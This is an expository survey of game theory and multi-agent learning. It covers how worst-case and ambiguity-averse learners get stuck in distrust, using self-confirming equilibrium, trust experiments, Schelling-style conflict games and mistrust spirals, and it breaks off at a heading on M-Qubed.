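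Simple learning models, which ignore how a player's present actions affect a partner's future behaviour, predict that cooperation will decline. This prediction was wrong for the fixed pairs but much closer for the shuffled groups. Erev and Roth add that unpredictable payoffs can also hold cooperation back by slowing each player's learning. When one player is slow to learn to cooperate, cooperating becomes less rewarding for the other, who then learns it more slowly too.

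## Why experience fails to correct the assumption

Minimax-Q receives evidence that its partner cooperates, but its worst-case rule gives that evidence no weight. An ambiguity-averse learner, which favors options with known odds, would respond to such evidence but may never take the action that would produce it.

An agent that plays safe may still get evidence about its partner, depending on what it observes. A defector in the stag hunt gets 0.75 if its partner cooperated and 0.5 if not, so it can tell from its payoff what the partner did. If defecting always gave 0.5, and the agent saw only its own payoff, it could keep defecting without learning anything about its partner. Similarly, someone who refuses to lend money never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it.

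### Beliefs that nobody tests

Missing evidence can leave players in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. In this steady state, each player does what seems best given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything it observes. But they may be wrong about what would happen if it tried something else, whereas in a Nash equilibrium players' beliefs are correct.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, combined this idea with ambiguity aversion. They imagine a large population for each role in a game. Chance matches the players, who play once and then move on to new opponents. A player who keeps using one strategy $s^*$ eventually learns how often each observable result occurs, and can rule out any pattern of behaviour among opponents that would have produced different frequencies. Let $\Sigma(s^*)$ be the set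 of patterns that remain. A player who assumes the worst can keep using $s^*$ forever if, for every other strategy $s$,

$$\min_{\sigma \in \Sigma(s^*)} U(s^*,\sigma) \;\geq\; \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma(s^*)} U(s,\sigma),$$

where $U$ is the average payoff. This is the maxmin expected utility rule, with the player's own experience determining the set of possibilities. On the left, every remaining pattern gives the same average, because the player has observed it. On the right, the worst case for an untried strategy may be far below its true value.

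A self-confirming belief need not be self-fulfilling. It can stay false indefinitely, because the player never sees what would refute it.

### The stakes example

In the main example of Battigalli and colleagues, a player can take a safe payoff or enter one of two games of matching pennies. In each game, the player and an opponent choose heads or tails, and the player wants to match. The safe payoff is 1.1 here, but it can be anything between 1 and 1.5.

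| Player's choice | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails | Average if opponents split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe option** | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| **Low stakes, heads** | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Low stakes, tails** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **High stakes, heads** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **High stakes, tails** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If a player maximises expected payoff and believes that opponents in the high-stakes game play heads with probability $q$, heads is worth $4q$ to that player and tails $4(1-q)$. The better of the two is worth at least 2 for any $q$. By the same reasoning, the low-stakes game is worth at least 1.5, so this player never takes the safe option.

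The player cannot settle in the low-stakes game either. If opponents there favoured heads, players would learn to choose heads too, and the opponents, who want a mismatch, would switch to tails. Play can settle only when both sides split evenly between heads and tails. The player then knows that the low-stakes game is worth exactly 1.5 and leaves for the high-stakes game, where the same process leads to an average of 2.

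A maximin player takes the safe option because it guarantees 1.1, while the alternative could yield only 1 in the low-stakes game and 0 in the high-stakes game. The player learns nothing about the opponents from this choice, so after a thousand rounds $\Sigma$ still contains every possible pattern and the player chooses the same way. It earns 1.1 forever, although 2 is available.

Battigalli and colleagues also cover less extreme players, using a rule by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji. The player assigns a probability $\mu(\sigma)$ to each possible pattern, and one version of the rule values a strategy at

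$$V(s) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \sum_{\sigma} \mu(\sigma)\, e^{-\alpha U(s,\sigma)}.$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 0, this is the ordinary expected payoff. As $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the lowest payoff among the patterns that the player considers possible. The high-stakes game looks least attractive to a player who believes that opponents either all play heads or all play tails, with equal probability. Under that belief, the game's value falls from 2 to 1.5 by the time $\alpha$ reaches about 0.26. At that level or above, a player used to the low-stakes game may stay there. The safe option can last only if $\alpha$ is at least about 6.9.

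The stakes example is a pure contest, but the same thing can happen when both players could gain. In another of the paper's games, two players decide simultaneously whether to stop or continue. A player who stops gets 1, and if only one stops, the other gets 2. If both continue, they play matching pennies for 4 or 0. Continuing has an expected payoff of at least 2 under any belief. Yet if ambiguity aversion is strong enough, everyone may stop because they fear a contest with unknown odds. A player who continued would then get 2 for certain, because the other player would have stopped. But a player who stops gets 1 whatever the other does, so players who see only their own payoffs never discover this.

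A coin toss would lead the maximin player in the stakes example to choose the high-stakes game, but only if the player were bound by the result. Choosing heads or tails at random in that game guarantees an average of 2, and minimax-Q would find this solution because it computes random policies. Once the coin has landed on heads, however, a player who fears the worst would rather take the safe 1.1 than play heads. Battigalli and colleagues therefore exclude this solution. They show that if players can commit to the result of the toss and observe their payoffs, ambiguity aversion has no effect on which equilibria exist.

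### Why ambiguity aversion adds steady states

The paper's main theorem is that as players become more ambiguity averse, every self-confirming equilibrium remains one, and new ones may appear. The proof compares the values of a player's current strategy and an untried one. A player who has used a strategy for a long time knows its average payoff, so ambiguity aversion does not affect its value. But the more ambiguity averse the player is, the less an untried strategy is worth to them. So if switching was unattractive before, it remains unattractive as ambiguity aversion increases.

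The theorem describes where play can come to rest, and doesn't predict which of these steady states players will reach. Very cautious players may still end up in a good equilibrium. It also depends on several assumptions:

- Players observe their own payoffs.
- The population is stationary, so past frequencies are a reliable guide to future ones.
- Players ignore how their actions affect others' later behaviour. This is reasonable when they will almost certainly never meet the same opponent again.
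- Players choose definite actions and can't commit to the result of a coin toss.

The second and third assumptions rule out a partner who reacts, so the theorem applies to lasting distrust among strangers rather than to two partners who provoke each other. Battigalli and colleagues expect similar reasoning to hold in repeated games but do not prove it.

If a player observes its own payoffs and learns the same things about its opponents whatever it does, ambiguity aversion makes no difference and only Nash equilibria remain. The stag hunt with the payoffs used here meets these conditions, but mutual defection is still possible because it is a Nash equilibrium.

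### Agents who experiment on purpose

The players in the 2015 paper care only about their current payoff. A patient player might accept a short-term loss to learn something useful. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) studies such players and finds that, under fairly general conditions, they still end up in a self-confirming equilibrium of the one-period game. Experimenting with an action becomes less valuable as the player learns about it, so the player eventually stops and may do so before finding the best action. *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control* (Battigalli and Lanzani, 2016) traces the connection to earlier work by Easley and Kiefer on optimal experimentation.

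One example in the 2019 paper is an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green. In each period, the player bets on a colour, wins 1 euro if that colour is drawn and learns only whether the bet won. The player initially thinks yellow's share is equally likely to be 2/3, 1/3 or 0. Black and yellow therefore have the same expected payoff at first, but of the two, only a bet on yellow provides information.

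A mildly ambiguity-averse player with $\alpha = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.39 can rationally plan to bet on yellow once, keep betting on it after a win and switch to black for good after a loss. If yellow's share is really 2/3, the first bet still loses a third of the time, and the player then bets on black forever, winning half as often as it could. A player who never tries yellow always ends up with this lower win rate. With $\alpha = 2$, trying yellow once beats always betting on black only if the discount factor is above about 0.53, so a more ambiguity-averse player must be more patient to experiment.

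Battigalli and colleagues call such outcomes "certainty traps". They prove that an ambiguity-averse player stops experimenting whenever an ambiguity-neutral player with the same beliefs would. When only one action has unknown odds, the ambiguity-averse player settles on an action at least as quickly as the neutral player and is no more likely to settle on the best one.

A player that dislikes unknown odds would typically pay more for a report on the contents of the urn than one that doesn't mind them. But here it can learn the odds only by making the bet it dislikes. The 2019 paper cites experiments by Anderson in which people were willing to pay more for information than the standard expected utility model would predict from how little they experimented.

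Battigalli, Catonini and colleagues (2018), in *Ambiguity Attitudes and Self-Confirming Equilibrium in Sequential Games*, found that the 2015 theorem can fail when players move in turn, because an ambiguity-averse player may not want to carry out its original plan. The theorem still holds if no player moves more than once in any one play of the game, as when one person decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to honour that trust. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, applied the theory to policies.

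Pozzi (2025), in *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, varied how much uncertainty players perceive instead of how much they dislike it. Considering more extreme possibilities can keep a player in its old habits even when its ambiguity aversion is mild. In the stakes example, suppose a player with an $\alpha$ of 0.3 has settled in the low-stakes game, worth 1.5. If it thinks opponents in the high-stakes game play heads either 40% or 60% of the time, with equal probability, it values that game at 1.98 and switches to it. If it comes to think they might all play heads or all play tails, the value drops to 1.43 and it stays in the low-stakes game. Pozzi applies the idea to a contracting game, where doubt can shut down a market and cause chronic worker shortages or underinvestment.

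### Trusting or walking away

*Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes a trust game in which a person can keep $5 or hand it to a stranger. If handed over, the $5 grows to $20, and the stranger either returns $10 or keeps everything. Handing over the money pays on average if the stranger is more than 50% likely to return the $10. A maximin player always keeps the $5. If 80% of strangers would return $10, the player gives up an average of $3 each time and never learns that most strangers would have returned the money.

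An agent that maximises its expected payoff can also get stuck when deciding whether to trust a stranger. Suppose it estimates trustworthiness from counts, as in fictitious play, and starts at 1 honoured and 2 betrayed. Its estimate is 1/3, so it keeps the money, and the counts never change because it never sees whether its trust would have been honoured. A pessimistic belief is therefore enough to stop it from trusting, and ambiguity aversion only makes it give up sooner. In the stag hunt, the wary player's counts improved even while it was defecting, because it could see its partner cooperate. The stakes example differs from both, since no belief makes the safe option best for an expected-payoff maximiser.

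Bad luck can also create a gloomy belief. Take an agent that starts at 1 honoured and 1 betrayed and trusts whenever the counts are at least equal. It stops for good once betrayals outnumber honoured trust. If 80% of strangers honour trust, the probability $x$ of this ever happening satisfies

$$x = 0.2 + 0.8x^2, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \tfrac14.$$

(The equation also has the solution $x = 1$, but it applies only when at least half of strangers betray.) One in four such agents becomes permanently distrustful, while the others go on trusting and learn the true rate. An agent that expects too much of strangers keeps meeting them and corrects its mistake, but one that expects too little stops meeting them and never finds out it was wrong. A group of these agents will therefore underestimate strangers on average, even though none started with a bias against trust.

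Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether such one-sided feedback keeps people cynical. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. One group received no feedback. A second group learned the other person's decision only when they chose to trust, so they could not find out when their distrust was mistaken. A third group learned the other person's decision in every case.

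*The Trust Gap*, by Jeremy Dean, describes a study in which 120 participants watched 56 videos of other people and each had €7.50 to keep or hand over. If they handed over the money and the other person shared, they got half of €30. Participants estimated that 52% of the people in the videos would share, but 80% did. Trusting therefore returned €12 on average. Those who received full feedback raised their estimate to 71% and trusted 70.1% of the time.

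Participants with full feedback became less cynical than those in the other two groups, while paying participants for accurate estimates did not remove the overall bias. These results are good evidence that missing feedback sustains cynicism, but weaker evidence about where cynicism comes from, since participants already underestimated others and even full feedback left the estimate 9 points too low. In *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, Fetchenhauer and colleagues mention another explanation, that people may systematically underestimate others to avoid costly mistakes.

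People also trust more often than their own estimates justify. In two earlier studies that Dunning and colleagues describe, participants put the chance that their partner would return money at 45% and 59%, while the actual rates were 79% and 90%. To risk the same $5 on a lottery, they wanted at least a 62% chance of winning in the first study and 75% in the second. By these answers, only 30% should have trusted their partner, but 64% and 56% did. Dunning and colleagues attribute the difference to a social norm, since people feel they ought to trust and do not want to insult the other person. Because this obligation leads people to trust, they learn whether their partners return the money, while a maximin player never trusts and so cannot learn this.

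The obligation seems to depend on how people interpret the situation. In two further studies, students trusted 63% and 56% of the time in a trust game, but cooperated only 31% and 36% of the time in a version with the same payoffs where both players chose simultaneously.

### What exploration can and cannot repair

A designer can make an agent try the trusting action occasionally, whatever its current estimate, or give the action an optimistic starting value. In the trust game, if 80% of strangers are trustworthy, the agent with counts of 1 honoured and 2 betrayed needs fewer than two acts of trust, on average, to bring its counts level. This takes about 33 encounters if it tries trusting in 5% of them. If only 20% of strangers were trustworthy, each trial would cost it $3 on average, or 15 cents when averaged over all encounters. This cost is modest unless a single betrayal can ruin the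 agent.

*Ethnic discrimination unlearned* found a similar benefit in people. Participants played a repeated trust game with White and Arab partners. In both groups, fair partners reciprocated on 75% of trials and unfair ones on 25%. Experience with these partners reduced the participants' ethnic bias in trust.

Exploration would also help the ambiguity-averse player in the theory of Battigalli and colleagues, even one who assumes the worst. If someone made this player trust strangers for long enough, it would learn that trusting yields $8 on average. It could then rule out every pattern of behaviour by strangers that would yield less on average, and would go on trusting by choice.

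Minimax-Q already explores at random, but exploration would not lead it to trust strangers. In the trust game, it would learn that trusting yields $10 if the stranger honours the trust and nothing otherwise. Because it judges each option by its worst outcome, it would compare nothing with the $5 it gets by keeping its money, and it would keep the money whether 20% or 99% of strangers were trustworthy. For this agent, the remedy has to be a change in the rule it uses to choose from the evidence.

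Occasional exploration can also mislead an agent about a partner that reacts. Suppose an agent in the repeated stag hunt normally defects but cooperates in a random 5% of rounds, and its partner plays tit-for-tat. When the agent cooperates, the partner is usually defecting in response to the agent's defection in the previous round. Cooperating therefore earns the agent an average of 0.05, while defecting earns it about 0.51. These averages are accurate, but they make the partner look hostile. If the agent cooperated for ten rounds in a row, it would get 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Testing whether a partner is a conditional cooperator therefore requires cooperating for several consecutive rounds.

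Feedback about other people's dealings lets the agent learn without taking a risk, as participants with full feedback did, but it helps only if someone is cooperating. In a population of stag hunters who all defect, complete records would show each of them that a lone cooperator gets 0. They would all be right about how the others behave, but the records would contain no example of how a partner responds to lasting cooperation.

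## How a small chance of a hostile partner spreads conflict

A small chance of meeting a hostile player can lead everyone to defect, even when nearly all players would prefer peace and they judge that chance correctly. *Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) introduces the problem with a story by the economist Thomas Schelling. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

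### The conflict game

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) turned Schelling's argument into a game. Two players simultaneously choose to attack or stay peaceful. A player who attacks loses $c$ but gains $m$ from striking first if the other stays peaceful. A player who stays peaceful loses $d$ if attacked.

| Player's payoff | Other attacks | Other stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
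| **Attack** | $-c$ | $m - c$ |
| **Stay peaceful** | $-d$ | $0$ |

The gain $m$ is smaller than the loss $d$, so aggression is a strategic complement. Each player knows its own cost but not the other's. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Hobbesian Trap* uses the simplest version, in which the two players' costs are independent and any cost between 0 and $C$ is equally likely.

A player that expects an attack with probability $p$ gets $(1-p)m - c$ on average from attacking and $-pd$ from staying peaceful. Attacking is better when

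$$c < m + p(d-m).$$

The very hostile players described earlier are those with costs below $m$, and the very peaceful ones are those with costs above $d$. Moderates, whose costs fall in between, want to match the other player's action.

### Fear that feeds on itself

Suppose $m = 0.1$, $d = 1$ and $C = 0.9$. Only the 11% of players with costs below 0.1 are hostile. But a player with a cost of 0.15 has to allow for the chance of meeting one of them. Staying peaceful would lose it 0.11 on average and attacking only 0.06, so it attacks, although it would have stayed peaceful if it had been sure the other player would. The same is true of every player with a cost between 0.1 and 0.2.

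Now 22% of players attack, and the others have to allow for that. If everyone with a cost below $x$ attacks, the best reply is to attack whenever one's own cost is below

$$m + \frac{x}{C}(d-m) = 0.1 + x.$$

Each round of reasoning therefore raises the cutoff by 0.1. After nine rounds it reaches 0.9, the highest possible cost, and every player attacks. They lose 0.45 each on average, although 89% of them would have been content with peace, in which they would have lost nothing. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this is the game's only equilibrium.

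With $C = 2$, the same calculation gives a cutoff of $0.1 + 0.45x$, and the increases shrink from round to round.

| Round of reasoning | Cutoff with $C = 0.9$ | Share attacking | Cutoff with $C = 2$ | Share attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11% | 0.1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 22% | 0.145 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 33% | 0.165 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.182 | 9% |

The cutoff settles at about 0.18, where 9% of players attack, 5% because they are hostile and 4% out of fear. Half of all players now have costs above $d$ and never attack, and their restraint spreads as fear does. Since at most half of players can attack, anyone with a cost above 0.55 is better off staying peaceful. That leaves at most 27.5% who might attack, so everyone with a cost above 0.35 is also better off staying peaceful, and so on down to 0.18. Baliga and Sjostrom call the spread of fear a hawkish cascade and the spread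 of restraint a dovish cascade.

When $C$ is above $d$, the share of players who attack is $m/(C-d+m)$. At $C = 1.1$, 50% attack, although 9% of players are committed to peace and another 9% are hostile. When $C$ is below $d$, nobody is committed to peace and everyone attacks, however small $m$ is.

### What the spread of fear depends on

Conflict spreads only if there are players at nearly every level of cost. In the example with $C = 0.9$, the hostile 11% provoke only those with costs between 0.1 and 0.2. If no players had costs in that range, the other 89% could stay peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström express this as a condition on $F(c)$, the share of players with costs below $c$. Conflict spreads to every player, however small $m$ is, if $F(c)\,d \geq c$ at every cost. A uniform distribution with $C$ below $d$ meets this condition, but one with few low-cost players may not.

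Distrust also has to be mutual for conflict to be the only equilibrium. If everyone knew one player's cost and it was at least 0.2, conflict would still be an equilibrium, but there would also be one in which that player stayed peaceful and only the hostile 11% of possible opponents attacked. With $C = 0.9$, a player's cost is that high 78% of the time.

The argument also assumes that players follow it to the end and expect others to do so. With $m = 0.001$ and $C = 0.9$, one player in 900 is hostile, and players need 45 rounds of reasoning to conclude that everyone attacks. Someone who stopped after ten rounds would conclude that fewer than 2% of players attack. The theorem is therefore a more convincing account of fear when a tenth of the population is hostile than when almost no one is.

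### The same game under the maximin rule

Under the maximin rule, a player attacks whenever $c$ is below $d$, so every moderate attacks. With $C = 0.9$, maximin players always attack, and players who weigh the odds end up doing the same. Ordinary expected-payoff reasoning is enough to produce universal aggression, so seeing it is not evidence that anyone has assumed the worst.

With $C = 2$ the two rules lead to very different results.

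| Both players follow the same rule, $C = 2$ | Expected payoff | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of players that attack** | 9% | 50% |
| **Pairs in which neither attacks** | 83% | 25% |
| **Average payoff** | −0.083 | −0.475 |

A player with a cost of 0.9 whose opponent weighs the odds loses 0.09 on average if it stays peaceful and 0.81 if it attacks. A player following the maximin rule still attacks, because it could lose at most 0.9 by attacking but as much as 1 by staying peaceful.

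The rule also changes how others behave if they know about it. A player that weighs the odds and knows it faces a maximin player expects an attack half the time, so it attacks if its own cost is below 0.55. That is true of 27.5% of players, three times as many as would attack an opponent like themselves. The additional 18% attack only because the other player follows the maximin rule, so in these cases the worst-case assumption causes the attack it is meant to guard against. If maximin players made up only a tenth of the population and everyone knew it, the share of attackers among the remaining players would rise from 9% to 12%.

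Baliga's slides include a real case used earlier by the political scientist Robert Jervis. In 1903, a British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one there, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money but would otherwise be no worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

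Some theorists of international relations hold that states have to assume the worst about each other. According to Brooks in *Dueling Realisms*, neorealists, who explain world politics mainly by the absence of any authority above states, give three reasons. War can destroy a state, nobody can be certain what another state intends or how long those intentions will last, and a state's own defences are its only real protection. *Intentions in Great Power Politics* applies the second reason to supposed cases of mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906, and argues that even these states were acutely uncertain about each other and so competed for security. Brooks replies that none of the three reasons compels a rational state to respond to the mere possibility of war instead of its probability. Military preparation is expensive, so a state that thinks an attack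 unlikely may sensibly accept slightly more danger for a stronger economy. In his view, the assumption that states are highly fearful explains most of what neorealists attribute to the lack of a world government, though he leaves open whether that assumption describes states well. The conflict game supports his distinction between possibility and probability. With $C = 2$, every player is uncertain about its opponent, yet 91% stay peaceful.

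### Talk that costs nothing

Players caught in the trap would have difficulty reassuring each other by saying they want peace, because everyone in this game wants the other to stay peaceful, including those who intend to attack. If one message were better at calming the opponent, everyone would send it, and it would carry no information.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way round this. Before acting, each player says either "Dove" or "Hawk". The messages cost nothing and bind nobody. In their equilibrium, what a player says and does depends on its cost:

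- **Very tough players**, with the lowest costs, say "Dove" and attack.
- **Fairly tough players**, with slightly higher costs, say "Hawk". They stay peaceful if the other also says "Hawk" and attack if it says "Dove".
- **Peaceable players**, with all the higher costs, say "Dove". They stay peaceful if the other also says "Dove" and attack if it says "Hawk".

Two players who both say "Hawk" then keep the peace, because the hostile players all say "Dove" and a "Hawk" message therefore shows that its sender is willing to be peaceful. Fairly tough players say "Hawk" because they care most about matching the other player's action, and after sending that message they always know what the other will do. Peaceable players avoid it because nearly everyone says "Dove", and saying "Hawk" to any of those players would lead to a fight. Hostile players avoid it because saying "Dove" lets them attack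 peaceable players who don't expect it.

The messages stop fear from spreading by removing some of the players who would have passed it on. With $m = 0.001$, $d = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, very tough players have costs below 0.077 and fairly tough players have costs between 0.077 and 0.087. Among those who say "Dove", 8.6% are very tough, which is enough of a threat to make any player with a cost below 0.087 attack. However, everyone with a cost between 0.077 and 0.087 has said "Hawk", so no one else attacks.

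Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of peace in this equilibrium approaches certainty as $m$ approaches zero. The table uses their equations, with $d = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, to show how rare hostile players must be for peace to be likely. Where there are two solutions, it gives the more peaceful one.

| First-strike gain $m$ | Hostile players | Peaceful pairs without talk | Peaceful pairs with talk |
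|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0% | No such equilibrium |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0% | 58% |
| 0.001 | 0.11% | 0% | 82% |
| 0.0001 | 0.011% | 0% | 93% |

The equilibrium exists only if $m$ is below about 0.086, so this kind of talk could not help the players in the original example. Even when it exists, the players may not reach it, because there is always another equilibrium in which everyone attacks regardless of the messages.

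Baliga and Sjöström illustrate their theory with British attempts to limit naval competition with Germany. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish stance and an arms race followed. In 1935, Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler was signing treaties he did not intend to keep, like a very tough player who says "Dove". They suggest that both sides may have been sincere doves in the Soviet–American test ban treaty of 1963. The three strategies are recognisable in these examples, but the examples do not test the theory, because Baliga and Sjöström classify each leader knowing what happened next.

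A maximin player cannot use such messages. The opponent can still attack whatever it has said, so the worst case is always an attack, and a maximin player with a cost below $d$ attacks whatever it hears. A less strict player that ruled out everything that could not happen in the equilibrium could trust an opponent after both had said "Hawk", but with $m = 0.001$ only about one pair in 7,000 does so. After two "Dove" messages, 8.6% of opponents would still attack, and this player would attack too, because it does so whenever an attack remains possible. If it said "Dove", it would behave exactly like a very tough player. Peaceable players trust a "Dove" message only while very tough players are rare, so with enough maximin players the arrangement would break down for everyone.

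Outsiders can worsen fear by what they say, as the hawkish extremist does in Baliga and Sjostrom's model. The extremist knows how averse one leader is to attacking, and sends a public message only when that leader would otherwise have stayed peaceful but is easily frightened into attacking. The other leader understands this and becomes much more likely to attack, so both leaders attack. If the extremist stays silent, the other leader learns that the first is not this easily frightened type, which rules out some of the opponents who would have kept the peace. Both sides are then more aggressive than if the extremist had not existed.

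### How common are tragic conflicts?

In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that conflicts between two sides that both want peace are unusual. In his model, an arms build-up gives other states good reason to be more afraid, even if they interpret it without bias. But a state that only wants security can sometimes reassure them by not building. Weak states, and states that would suffer badly from an arms race or war, are especially likely to do this. A concession has to carry some risk to be convincing, because an aggressor could make a riskless one too. A maximin state would refuse to take that risk, so it could not reassure anyone in this way.

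Kydd's model has a few distinct types of state instead of a continuous range, so fear cannot spread through a series of small steps. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if greedy states are rare enough in his model, the others have no reason to arm. In a 2005 book, Kydd concluded that tragic spirals probably make up a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that this conclusion can fail when the players meet repeatedly and sometimes misread each other. In each round of the model, one player moves first, and the other sees a signal of that move before replying. The players take turns moving first. Hostile players always defect. The others prefer mutual cooperation, but their cooperative moves occasionally look like defection.

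With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier and an error rate of 1%, a first mover who believes the other is hostile with probability $\mu$ gets $0.99(1-\mu)$ from cooperating and 0.5 from defecting. It cooperates if $\mu$ is below 0.495. Suppose both players want peace, and each starts with a 10% fear that the other is hostile. A misreading in the first round then has these consequences:

1. The first player cooperates, but the second sees a defection. The second player's fear rises to $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01)$, or 92%.
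2. The second player moves first in the next round and defects.
3. The first player doesn't know that the other misread its move. It allows for an error in either round, but its fear still rises to 85%, so it defects from then on.
4. Each now sees the other defect in every round. A frightened player and a hostile one would both do this, so neither learns anything more, and the conflict is permanent.

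If both players could see the signal, the first would know that the other had misread its move. It would excuse the hostile reply and keep cooperating until the other read its move correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful players are then certain to reach lasting cooperation. A false signal that only one side sees is much more harmful, because the other side mistakes the reply for unprovoked hostility.

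This permanent trap does not by itself contradict Kydd. A misreading in the first round affects 1% of peaceful pairs, while 19% of all pairs include at least one hostile player, and the trap becomes rarer as errors become rarer. The result from a version with short memories, in which each player knows only the latest signal, does contradict him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky interpret this version as a series of generations who know that they are in conflict but not how it began.

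In that version, conflict between peaceful players eventually stops. As rounds pass, there are more points at which an error could have started the conflict, so it becomes weaker evidence about the other side. With an initial fear of 10% and an error rate of 1%, a player's fear falls below 49.5% by the twelfth round, and the next first mover tries cooperating, after which the process starts again. If errors are rarer, conflicts begin less often but last longer, because a defection is stronger evidence of hostility. The following figures apply their solution to the same stag hunt.

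| Initial fear | Error rate | Rounds between fresh starts | Peaceful pairs' rounds with a defection | Share of all conflict that is tragic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 12 | 6.3% | 21% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 118 | 5.7% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 11 | 0.6% | 23% |

Making errors ten times rarer hardly reduces conflict between peaceful players. About a fifth of all rounds with a defection involve two peaceful players, which is more than Kydd's conclusion suggests but far from a majority. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider their result closer to the neorealist view that tragic conflict is common.

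The players in this model care only about the current round, so none will risk a loss now to test whether the other would cooperate later. More patient players might end a conflict sooner. The model also assumes that everyone knows how many rounds have passed. Without that assumption, the cycles still occur, but the fresh starts no longer follow an exact schedule.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky see a similar pattern in Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars between 1851 and a power-sharing agreement in 1957. Hard-line leaders negotiated the agreement, so it does not seem to have resulted from either side softening its aims. Other research supports the link between distrust and conflict more directly. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024), the published version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's study, cites Dominic Rohner and colleagues, who found that exposure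 to ethnic conflict in Uganda reduced people's trust in others. It also describes an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues, in which Croatian students became more hostile to Serbs after hearing Serbian radio made for a Serbian audience. Neither study measures how many conflicts are tragic, since that would require knowing what each side would have done if it had trusted the other.

In the model, clearer signals and less initial fear reduce conflict most when combined. If international organisations only help states read each other's actions, conflicts start less often but last longer. In the table, reducing initial fear from 10% to 1% at the same error rate cuts conflict within peaceful pairs by about 90%.

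## How learners can limit losses and still cooperate

An agent that never prepares for the worst can earn less than one that always does. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) trained one agent purely to cooperate and paired it with a partner that learned only to raise its own reward in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the other player 0. By the end of training, the cooperator earned about 0.7 a round and its partner 3.7. The cooperator would have been guaranteed at least 1 a round if it had always defected.

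### A floor under the average

The danger is greatest when the other player can predict the learner. Crandall and Goodrich tested learners in rock-paper-scissors against a "seer", an opponent that always knows the learner's current strategy but not the outcome of any randomisation. A learner that always played the action it estimated to be best was predictable, so the seer exploited it for the whole game. A learner that could fall back on the maximin strategy eventually earned its security level of 0.5 a round, which even a seer could not reduce.

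The security level is a floor under an agent's long-run average, so the agent doesn't have to defend it in every round. If its total losses below the floor never exceed $L$, its average over $t$ rounds is at least

$$v - \frac{L}{t}.$$

Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma has a security level of 0.2 and is willing to lose a total of 10 points. It can cooperate with a defector for 50 rounds and still have an average payoff of at least 0.199 over 10,000 rounds. If the partner starts to reciprocate, the agent earns 0.4 more per round than its security level and recovers the 10 points in 25 rounds.

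This argument helps only patient agents. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 50 rounds carry more than 99% of the weight, so an agent exploited throughout them would have almost nothing left to gain from later cooperation. An impatient agent needs a much smaller budget for losses, or a partner that responds quickly.

### The security level as a threat

An agent can also use its partner's security level to make cooperation stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that has been cooperating for 0.6 a round can gain 0.4 by defecting once. Suppose the agent would answer any defection by defecting forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. The partner could then get at most 0.2 a round, its security level, and would lose 0.4 in every later round. It has no reason to defect if

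$$0.4 \leq \frac{0.4\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is, if } \gamma \geq 1/2.$$

The agent can't make a harsher threat, because the partner can always secure 0.2 by defecting. Milder threats work only on more patient partners. For instance, if the punishment left the partner with 0.4 a round, the partner's discount factor would have to be at least 2/3.

A worst-case player also holds its partner to 0.2, but from the first round and whatever the partner does. The partner cannot avoid the punishment by cooperating, so it has no incentive to cooperate. Grim trigger also punishes by defecting, but it produces cooperation because it defects only after the partner has.

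In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, defecting both protects the agent and punishes its partner, but in Chicken, protection and punishment require opposite actions. An agent guarantees itself at least 0.33 by swerving, but it can limit its partner to 0.33 only by driving straight, and if the partner also drives straight, both get 0. An agent that always falls back on its maximin strategy, swerving, therefore can't punish its partner.

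Giving way in Chicken also invites exploitation. In *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) argue that two learners that both guarantee their security level can't be in equilibrium in repeated Chicken, because the designer of either one would do better to replace it with a program that never swerves.

Grim trigger also has a practical weakness, since a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Shorter punishments are often enough to deter defection. With a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection lower the partner's payoff by 0.68, more than the 0.4 it gained by defecting.

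### M-Qubed's budget for losses

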